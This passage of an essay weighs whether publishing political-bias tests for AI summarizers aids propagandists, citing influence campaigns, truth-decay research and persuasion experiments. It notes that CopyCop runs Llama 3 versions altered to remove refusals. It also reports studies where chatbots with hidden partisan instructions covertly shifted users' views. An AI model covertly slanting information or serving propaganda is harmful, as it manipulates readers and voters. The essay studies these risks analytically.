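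CopyCop took the same course. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other people have altered to remove the usual refusals. The alteration can make a model worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's sites have published requests for clarification generated by the model and output in the wrong format. Avoiding the companies' safeguards therefore somewhat lowers the quality of the output, but this has not stopped the network, which created at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025.

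These reports are biased because AI companies mostly find campaigns that use their products in recognizable ways. A propagandist who used swap-and-restore on a laptop would not appear in the companies' records, so the absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it may seem. It is more telling that so many campaigns of different sizes managed without this method.

Many propagandists had enough text but too few readers. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single request by a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign to promote a supposed research institute, in which the operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the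 institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

The French agency's websites attracted little attention either, although Anthropic says it intervened before they could build an audience. CopyCop is an exception, because sympathetic influencers regularly spread its invented scandals to large audiences. In each case, another way to write slanted text would have added few readers, and the number of readers is what matters for *N*, the count of slanted summaries that reach readers only because of a publication.

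### Less capable attackers

Assessments of uplift should include actors less capable than Russian and Chinese state operations. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against focusing only on the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less money and expertise. A local activist or a small marketing firm may gain from a publication that an intelligence service would ignore.

Publishing a method can help amateurs even when experts could easily have reproduced it. That concern is weaker for the name-swap test because amateurs have an easier option. Anyone who can paste an article into a chatbot can ask for a hostile summary of it, while swap-and-restore also requires swapping the names first and restoring them afterward.

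The people most likely to benefit are those whom the chatbot companies have banned and who cannot run a capable model themselves. They could use an old summarizer such as BART with swapped names. But installing BART takes some technical skill, and someone who has it can probably install a small chatbot instead. Kennedy and colleagues' results for Qwen 3 suggest that a small model will often fail to produce the requested slant, so this group may have a few members. They could instead delete the sentences they dislike from an ordinary summary.

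### Hidden bias in a trusted summarizer

A different objection is that an openly requested slant is a poor substitute for a hidden one. DCWeekly had to build a fake newspaper before readers would take its articles seriously. Readers already trust a summary in a well-known browser, and they have no reason to suspect that anyone wanted it slanted. Zhou and Tan add that political bias can be hard to notice in a single article. Bias can also arise without an attacker. When Huang and colleagues gave models balanced sets of articles, only 4 to 22 percent of the content in the summaries reflected the center, whereas a balanced summary would have had a third.

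This is a good reason to think that a slanted summarizer could do more harm than a slanted website, but it doesn't show that publishing a bias test gives anyone the power to do that harm. Only the company that runs a browser's summarizer can change it, and the company employs people who could measure and alter the model's politics without reading Zhou and Tan. In the formula, *a* is close to zero for outsiders and *b* is close to one for the company.

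A publicist without control of a summarizer might still exploit it by writing articles whose slant survives summarization. Published audits could help, since the study of AI browsers suggested which kinds of slant tend to survive. But the publicist could learn much the same by summarizing a few drafts, so here too the research would save some time rather than provide a new ability.

### "Someone else would publish it"

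Authors who want to play down the risk often argue that another group would soon publish the same result, or that earlier papers have already revealed most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard both arguments. If ten groups discover a harmful method and each publishes because the other nine might, the method becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it secret. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that each author ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

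Zhou and Tan cannot defend publishing on the grounds that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already published a stronger attack in 2021. One can object that an author who cannot influence the other groups gives up the benefits of publishing without preventing the harm. But a shared norm fails when authors reason this way, and authors in a small field do influence one another.

The defense that attackers can ask a chatbot relies on products that hundreds of millions of people can use, rather than on papers that other bias researchers might write. Chatbots exist partly because AI researchers published their work, so a critic could say that this defense also relies on other people's publications. But no rule that political bias researchers adopted in 2023 or later could have withdrawn GPT-3 or Llama, which their field did not control.

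### The wider family of methods

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to consider the methods that may develop from a paper as well as the paper itself. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics replied that its text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Other researchers soon built models that were easier to control. Someone might similarly combine the name-swap test with better measures of slant and produce a tool much more useful to a propagandist.

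The case for uplift is stronger for this wider family, and CopyCop is the best example. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs its websites, complained in January 2025 that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news." He wanted to train models from a Russian perspective and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use. Dougan has some technical skill and computers reportedly funded by Russian military intelligence, but he has not been satisfied with the results, so he falls in the middle range where publications help most.

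The research that might help a propagandist is about changing a model's politics. One candidate is Gaebler and colleagues' method of scoring answers and training on the preferred ones. Another is Tam's method of steering a model's partisanship, because Tam tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the models that CopyCop probably uses. Tam found that a single direction in one layer of the model's internal activity could distinguish one American party's posts from the other's with an AUC of 0.945, which means that, given one post from each party, it would rank them correctly about 94 or 95 times in 100.

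However, Tam's direction fits Dougan's purpose imperfectly, because it separates Democrats from Republicans and he wants support for the Russian government. Finding a new direction would require suitable data. Tam used 190,491 posts and stored 6.6 terabytes of activations from them. Dougan already knew that he could train a model on articles with the slant he wanted, so he did not lack the basic idea. A publication would help him more if it included a ready-made score or training data for pro-Russian slant, neither of which the name-swap test provides.

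## Truth decay and the wider harm attributed to disinformation

The third premise of the case against publishing is that slanted summaries do harm. The most direct harm would be persuading readers of something unfair, which the next section examines. Many people also fear that disinformation does wider harm by weakening the agreement on facts and the trust that political debate depends on, even among people who never believed a particular false story.

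### RAND's account of truth decay

Kavanagh and Rich (2018), in *Truth Decay*, a report for the research organization RAND, gave this wider harm a name and a definition. They define truth decay as four related trends in American public life:

| Trend | Example | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree more about facts and well-supported interpretations of facts | The share of Americans who thought it extremely important to vaccinate children fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 54 percent in 2015 | Polls exist, but few researchers have analyzed them rigorously |
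| The line between opinion and fact blurs | Newspaper columns that mix reporting with commentary | "Much less rigorous" |
| Opinion and personal experience gain volume and influence relative to fact | Round-the-clock news channels that fill most of their extra hours with commentary | "Much less rigorous" |
| People lose trust in sources of facts that they used to respect | The share with high confidence in newspapers fell from 35 percent in 1997 to 27 percent in 2017 | "Solid" |

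The first trend Kavanagh and Rich describe is disagreement that grows while the evidence stays the same or gets stronger. It does not include ordinary scientific revision.

*Truth Decay* proposes four main causes for the diminishing role of facts in American public life. People have always preferred information that confirms their beliefs, but social media, the spread of disinformation and other changes in the media have made this habit more consequential. Schools have too little time to teach civics and critical thinking, and political and social polarization gives each side its own version of events. The report identifies the most damaging consequences as the erosion of civil debate, political paralysis, people's withdrawal from civic life and uncertainty about national policy.

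Kavanagh and Rich developed their truth decay framework from discussions with about 170 RAND staff and a review of more than 250 articles and books, and they call it tentative. They originally listed disinformation as a consequence of truth decay, then moved it to the causes. They also think that the causes, trends and consequences all influence one another. Their framework gives a plausible account of how disinformation could lead to wider harm, but it does not estimate how much of the harm comes from disinformation.

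Some of the trends are also old. Kavanagh and Rich found signs of both trends involving opinion in the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. They found no evidence that disagreement about facts had increased in those periods, and the loss of trust seemed less severe than it is today.

RAND's later work has filled some of the gaps. *News in a Digital Age* compared news reports across several decades and types of media, and found some evidence that reporting had become more subjective. According to infoDOCKET's *New report from RAND* (2019), many of the changes were subtle, and the results do not necessarily generalize. In 2025, RAND published a report on rebuilding shared norms for using information. Its coauthor Ray Block argued in a podcast episode, Democracy Works' *Fixing the information ecosystem starts with us* (2025), that ordinary people have at least as large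 a role in this as algorithms and AI.

Recent polling complicates even the best-supported trend. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center, surveyed 1,036 American adults and found that trust in federal information about inflation, health care and other subjects had fallen since 2024. But the parties moved in opposite directions as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. These shifts seem to reflect whether people's own party was in power more than a general decline in respect for facts.

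### What slanted and false summaries could add

Of the invented summaries of Mayor Brandt's budget, the false one said that all nine libraries had closed. A resident who believed it would disagree with better-informed neighbors about a plain fact, which is the first trend. The neighbors could settle the matter by visiting a library, and the resident might then trust the summary's source less, which is the fourth trend.

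Suppose one resident reads the slanted summary, which omits the new buses and the auditor's warning, and another reads a version that includes both but omits the job losses. Neither has read anything false, but one may conclude that the mayor was reckless and the other that she was responsible. Each may regard their conclusion as what the facts show, which is closest to the second trend, the blurring of opinion and fact.

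Kavanagh and Rich give a similar example from the debate about immigration. Supporters may cite its overall economic benefits but omit the industries where some workers lose out. Opponents may cite the cost of welfare without mentioning that only certain immigrants are eligible for it. Kavanagh and Rich explicitly count the misleading use of true facts as part of truth decay.

A slanted summary would probably add less to the other trends. It increases the volume of opinion only if it keeps an article's quotations and drops its figures, and it reduces trust only if readers discover the slant. Readers are less likely to notice an omission than an error, but a slant that nobody notices can continue for longer.

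The framework also does not account for how a popular summarizer could reduce disagreement while leaving the public less well informed. If millions of people read summaries with the same omission, they may agree with one another more because they all lack the same information.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argue that realistic fake recordings also make it easier for liars to deny what really happened and avoid responsibility for it. Once people know that anyone can fake a video, a politician who appears in a real one can call it a fake. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. A politician can gain it without faking anything, even if the public has never believed a fake.

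Politicians already dismiss damaging evidence as fake. In 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos." In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such claims work by running five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a report of an insensitive or embarrassing remark actually made by one of four former politicians, two from each party.

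In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented one that dismissed the report as misinformation. One version appealed to the general difficulty of knowing what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

When the report was in writing, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of participants opposed the politician after no response, compared with 32 to 34 percent after a claim of misinformation. The claims were more effective than an apology and worked on people of both parties, even supporters of the party opposed to the politician's own. When the report was on video, only one of four comparisons showed a significant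 gain, when the politician blamed opponents in an experiment held just after the 2022 elections.

These are substantial effects for a single short statement, but the experiments are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Schiff and colleagues did not vary how much participants knew about fakery, so the results do not establish that this knowledge makes the excuse work. Claims of misinformation were only "at least as effective" as a simple denial that didn't mention it, so some of the dividend may come from denying the scandal at all.

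The researchers also expected the claims to reduce trust in the media, but found no significant effect in any of the four experiments that tested this. Trust may have been too low to fall much further, since only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no response said they trusted the media. A single statement is also a poor test of how years of such statements might affect trust.

Nobody in these experiments blamed a biased summarizer, but a politician could. For example, if an AI summary accurately reported that Governor Marsh, from the earlier example, approved a bridge contract without asking for a second bid, Marsh could reply that university researchers have found political bias in such summaries. The reply would be true in general, but it would mislead readers about this summary. It would also be a weaker excuse than a claim of fakery, because anyone can check the summary against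 the original article.

### Is the problem exaggerated?

Some researchers think that accounts like these overestimate how common misinformation is and how much effect it has. In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) identify six misconceptions. They argue that the internet is full of memes and entertainment rather than misinformation, and that researchers concentrate on social media because it is convenient to study. They also reject the popular claim that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, because the result depends on the definition of misinformation.

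The other three misconceptions concern the effects of misinformation. Altay and colleagues point out that people who share or comment on a story do not necessarily believe it. They think people are more often uninformed than misinformed, and that surveys exaggerate how many hold false beliefs. Finally, misinformation often reaches people who already agree with it, so it may change their behavior very little.

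If they are right, a few more slanted summaries would do little harm. In *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, Altay told PsyPost that misinformation is largely a symptom of deeper problems, such as distrust of institutions and hostility between parties. Kavanagh and Rich also call "fake news" a symptom and consider a narrow focus on it misplaced. The two sides disagree more about how alarming the situation is than about its causes.

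One good reply to the critics is that their estimates often cover only the most obvious falsehoods. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper in *Science Advances* which found that clearly false news presented as real made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. That figure would not include a slanted summary of a real article. Slant in widely used summarizers could be far more common than fabricated news, although each instance would probably do less harm.

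The other reply is that disinformation can succeed without convincing anyone. *Misinformation as Strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes campaigns that aim to make people unsure what is true and to undermine their trust in institutions. Counting the people who believe a false story would miss this effect. But it is easy to assert that disinformation creates uncertainty and hard to measure it, and the experiments by Schiff and colleagues found no effect on media trust, which is a reason for caution. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary from within the field, treats the polarized debate itself as a problem.

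### Are "fake news" and "post-truth" useful terms?

In *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues for abandoning the terms "fake news" and "post-truth". He says that they have no stable meaning, that older words such as "lie" and "misleading" are adequate, and that politicians use the new terms as propaganda against their critics.

The literature supports much of this complaint. The 0.15 percent estimate covers only fabricated stories, while Kavanagh and Rich's definition of fake news also includes news framed to mislead. The slanted Brandt summary could be fake news only under the second definition. Schiff and colleagues used "false and misleading" instead of "fake news" in their invented responses because a pilot study had confirmed that the latter was polarizing.

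Jessica Pepp, Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken reply in *Why We Should Keep Talking about Fake News* (2022) that these reasons are too weak to justify giving up the term "fake news". A word can be vague and open to abuse and still pick out something worth discussing. This seems right in general, but it doesn't help much with summaries, for which "slanted" and "false" are clearer.

The objection applies less to "truth decay" because Kavanagh and Rich define the term carefully and reject the idea of a "post-fact" world, observing that facts and data have become more important in most fields outside politics. The term still combines four trends that have different histories, and the evidence for them is very uneven. Anyone who says slanted summaries contribute to truth decay should therefore specify which trend they mean.

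### Distrust without an attacker

Publishing a bias test could cause harm even if no propagandist uses it. People who hear that AI summaries are politically biased may stop believing accurate ones. They may then turn to a worse source or ignore the subject.

Lower trust is sometimes warranted. Kavanagh and Rich note that sound journalism has also reduced trust by exposing corruption and the failings of the financial industry. Readers should likewise trust a slanted summarizer less, and the harm comes when they lose trust in summaries that deserve it.

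A warning is useful if it improves discernment, which one can write as

*D* = *A* − *S*,

where *A* is the percentage of accurate summaries that readers trust and *S* is the percentage of slanted ones. Suppose that readers trust 70 percent of accurate summaries and 50 percent of slanted ones, so that *D* is 20 points. If a warning lowers these figures to 65 and 30, *D* rises to 35 and readers have become more discerning. If it lowers them to 50 and 30, *D* is still 20, and readers have only become more distrustful.

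Experiments on other kinds of warning give some reason to worry. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that general warnings did not help people recognize manipulated videos but made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

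Neither study concerned political bias in summaries. A specific warning, such as "this program tends to call the president the vice president", should be easier to apply than a general one. A general warning such as "AI summaries are biased" is the most likely to become a headline, but it doesn't help readers tell a good summary from a bad one.

This cost is missing from the earlier comparison between the harm of slanted summaries, *N* × *h*, and the benefit of publishing, *B*. If *W* is the harm from unwarranted distrust, publishing does more harm than good when

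*N* × *h* + *W* > *B*.

*W* can be greater than zero even if no attacker ever uses the method.

*W* is probably small for a single technical paper, because few people will hear of the paper and many are already wary. AP-NORC found that 49 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the reliability of information from AI chatbots and search results. But confidence had improved somewhat since 2024, and the share of adults who used chatbots daily had risen from 6 to 11 percent.

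Distrust may not change what people read, either. In RAND's *What Americans Think of the News*, a third of respondents said they used news sources they considered less reliable. If readers of AI summaries behave the same way, a warning might not stop them from reading summaries, whether accurate or slanted. The greater caution that Zhou and Tan hope for would then have to come mainly from the companies that deploy summarizers.

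## Do slanted and AI-written texts change what people believe?

The most direct harm a slanted summary could do is change a reader's opinion unfairly. Experiments show that AI-written text can change opinions, sometimes by a lot, but much depends on how people encounter it. Reading an article for a survey differs greatly from debating a chatbot, and both differ from glancing at a summary that seems neutral. The name-swap case is most like the last of these, which researchers have studied least.

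### Articles that people have to read

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested propaganda on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. Each participant read articles on two of the topics and then rated their main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. As a control, participants also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading about them.

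Among people who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's. When the researchers dropped the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6 percent, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda. With better-written prompts and only the most persuasive article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent. That last figure overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers chose the best articles using survey results that a propagandist would not have.

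These are large effects, but the conditions were ideal for persuasion. Participants could not scroll past the article, and many had probably never thought about the claim. They gave their opinion right after reading a text that asserted it, and nobody asked them again later. The small gap in persuasiveness between human and AI text is probably a more reliable finding, and it fits the later evidence that DCWeekly's articles were about as persuasive after the site adopted AI as before.

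### Persuasion in conversation

Conversation is more persuasive than a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, while reading a 200-word message moved them by about 7. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

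The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more inaccurate claims, but the inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Llama to use invented evidence, it was no more persuasive than before. This suggests that a slanted text can persuade people without false statements.

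*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. A news summary is only a few sentences long, so it lacks the volume of facts that seems to give chatbots their advantage.

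A model can also influence people without arguing openly. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The chatbot had hidden liberal instructions for some participants, hidden conservative instructions for others, and none for the rest. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who used the one without hidden instructions.

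In the other task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot gave 5.0 more to education and took 6.6 from public safety. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative one stressed security and the liberal one stressed fairness. This framing resembles slant in a summary, although 48 percent of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion of the budget, and readers of a summary do not. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

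These chatbots had instructions to be biased, whereas a summarizer's bias toward a name is usually unintended. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested both situations. They measured the political positions of 43 models and had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. The voters moved an average of 3.5 points toward the model's position, but the effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they detected no effect, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful one. A model can therefore have a measurable political lean that does not noticeably influence the people who talk to it.

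### Summaries that seem neutral

A one-sided summary can influence readers even when the other side's facts are on the same page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four favorable, four unfavorable and four neutral results. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they added no information.

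Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a favorable one had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more positive, and those who saw an unfavorable one 0.27 more negative, or about 0.4 points each on the six-point scale. Unfavorable summaries also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, though slightly less than they affected attitudes. Favorable ones had no significant effect on either. Favorable summaries changed attitudes most among people who trusted AI or knew little about the topic.

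Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of selection unusually well, but their summaries were more lopsided than most slanted news. Participants could not click on the results to learn more, and they answered the questions immediately. The topics were health controversies, on which many people have weaker opinions than about presidents.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, come closer to political news. They had 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The text came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote an ordinary version, a liberal one and a conservative one. Afterward, participants gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate:

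| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal version changed the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. The most interesting result is that the ordinary summary also made readers slightly more liberal, although nobody had asked GPT-4o for a slant. However, this effect was not significant within any of the three groups separately, and comparing the summary with Wikipedia cannot show which text was more neutral. The result is also somewhat at odds with the null finding of Aldahoul and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that few people have a firm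 opinion about what a strike in 1919 implies for today.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that Americans across party lines were more receptive to strongly partisan headlines after a language model had toned them down. It also notes that a new frame may sway headline readers because they have no further text to check it against. Readers who see a summary but never open the article are in the same position. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, participants searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who held the view the rankings favored rose from 135 before the search to 159 afterward.

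It is less clear how much a chatbot's apparent neutrality adds to its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced its success in correcting mistaken beliefs by 28 percent. But when Fisher and colleagues gave participants a biased chatbot, the 54 percent who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as the others. That comparison is weaker evidence, because it was not randomized and the groups were small. A warning in advance may also reduce a chatbot's influence more than a suspicion that forms during the conversation. Even the warnings left most of ChatGPT's effect intact, and the effect they weakened was the correction of errors.

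### What this means for the name-swap case

None of these experiments showed readers the two summaries from a name-swap test. The history experiment is the best guide, because its summaries were accurate and differed in framing. Its ordinary GPT-4o summaries are more relevant than the deliberately liberal and conservative ones, since the bias Zhou and Tan found was also unintended.

The effect of a name-swap difference is probably smaller than 0.14 standard deviations. Many of the paired summaries in Zhou and Tan's study were nearly identical, and an extra mention of a politician or of his "administration" doesn't consistently favor one political side. The bias may also be strongest for very famous politicians, about whom readers already have firm opinions. Little-known candidates' reputations would be easier to change, but a summarizer is less likely to have learned any bias about them.

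### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Daniel Karell, the history experiment's senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that small effects "could compound" if someone often asks chatbots for facts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot began to argue quietly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

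Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert effect would amount to about 1 percentage point and the open effect to about 21. Weekly surveys did not clearly show that the covert effect grew.

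One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on those whom the argument did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received it:

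0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity does not fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212. Yet users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

A chatbot that waits for users to raise a subject is at a disadvantage compared with a news summarizer, because a reader who requests a summary of an article about the governor has already chosen the subject. A smaller experiment within the same study is more relevant here. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present social media either favorably or in a balanced way. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 percent of that effect (0.101) remained three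 weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a lasting effect when people have a reason to raise the subject, although these participants had a conversation rather than just reading a few sentences.

### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. These fears assume that AI will make false and misleading content more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized. On quantity, they argue that misinformation is already abundant and free, but the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it, often because of partisanship or distrust of institutions. If demand and attention are the limits, most additional misinformation will go unread.

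Similarly, they argue that a more convincing false article has no effect on people who never see it, and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because reliable news is so much more common, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. AI also does not reduce the cost of getting a personalized message to the right person, and targeted political messages usually have limited effects.

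The later experiments support them on personalization, which added little in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They anticipated the role of conversation less well. In 2023, they set aside the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, in which it can outperform skilled people. This does not refute the point about reach, because recipients still have to answer the messages.

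In another reply, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists who save money on writing can spend it on fake accounts and credible-looking websites, which could help them reach more people. This is plausible, but some of the campaigns described earlier had plenty of AI-written text and few readers, which suggests that the saved money does not easily buy an audience.

The argument about demand is weakest for a popular summarizer, because people don't have to want slanted news to get it from a tool they use to save time. If people mostly read mainstream outlets, as Simon and colleagues say, a summarizer that slants articles from those outlets could reach people whom a propaganda site never would. Simon and colleagues largely leave accidental errors by AI tools out of their argument and see no clear way for such errors to spread and create a serious risk to society, but that view was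 more reasonable before browsers offered to summarize every page.

### The elections of 2024 to 2026

The first big test was in 2024, when many countries held elections with generative AI widely available. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Both had helped write the 2023 argument, so they were assessing their own forecast. A review of this kind cannot rule out a small effect in a close race, but it counts against the more dramatic predictions.

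The available figures for the 2026 American midterms cover how people used chatbots rather than how they voted. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from the last week of September. About 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75 percent.

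These percentages are low, but they are shares of conversations, not people. At a rate of 0.51 percent, someone who had 200 conversations during the campaign would average about one about the election. The figures also exclude summaries in browsers and search engines, which people may read without thinking of this as asking an AI about politics. On the evidence so far, the skeptics were right to emphasize reach but underestimated how persuasive AI could be once people were paying attention to it.

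### How reach, effect and persistence combine

A simple calculation shows why a weak slant can matter more than a strong one. Let *R* be the number of people who read a slanted text about a candidate, *e* the average immediate change in their opinion on a 100-point scale, and *p* the share of that change that remains on election day. The total change in opinion is

*R* × *e* × *p*.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

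| | Strong slant on an obscure site | Weak slant in a popular summarizer | Swap-and-restore on the obscure site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of slanted text (*R*) | 5,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Immediate effect in points (*e*) | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share remaining (*p*) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total change in points | 16,000 | 160,000 | 1,000 |

The site publishes its articles a month before the election, so much of their effect has faded by election day. The summarizer has 20 million users and gives 2 percent of them a slanted summary about the candidate in the final days, when they have less time to forget it. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers added a partisan stance to a similar share of neutral articles, 1.6 percent. Each slanted summary shifts opinion by 0.5 points out of 100. That is a fifth of the effect of GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries, which was 0.10 on a scale from 1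 to 5, or 2.5 points out of 100. In total, the summarizer still changes opinion ten times as much as the site.

That result depends on all the slanted summaries favoring the same side. If 55 percent of them helped the candidate and 45 percent hurt the candidate, most of the changes would cancel out, leaving a net change of 16,000 points, the same as the site's. A consistent tilt, such as Edge's stronger moderation of right-leaning articles, is therefore more worrying than scattered errors of the same size. The site's total may also be too high. If three-quarters of its readers already agreed with it and did not change their minds, the total would fall to 4,000.

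The last column represents a propagandist who learned swap-and-restore from a published paper. The method gives the propagandist a summarizer's weak slant but not its 20 million users. The propagandist would change opinion by 1,000 points, and would change it 16 times as much by publishing the strongly slanted articles instead.

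## Does publication help those who defend against slant?

The fourth premise of the case against publishing is that the benefits, including protection against slant, do not outweigh the harm. Zhou and Tan expect their work to help people build that protection. Not all research helps people defend against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make nuclear weapons but does not help anyone build a better bunker.

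### What defenders need from a publication

Defenders, like attackers, gain little from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession). Shevlane and Dafoe think this is especially likely for large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers. A paper can also help by warning people about a danger, but the warning is redundant if everyone already knows about it.

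The benefit also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. A rough formula combines these factors:

chance that publication protects someone = (1 − *k*) × *f* × *s*,

where *k* is the probability that defenders would have had the knowledge anyway, *f* is the probability that they find an effective fix, and *s* is the share of people at risk whom the fix reaches. With invented numbers, a flaw in a web browser might have *k* = 0.3, *f* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.9, which gives 0.60. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to almost everyone.

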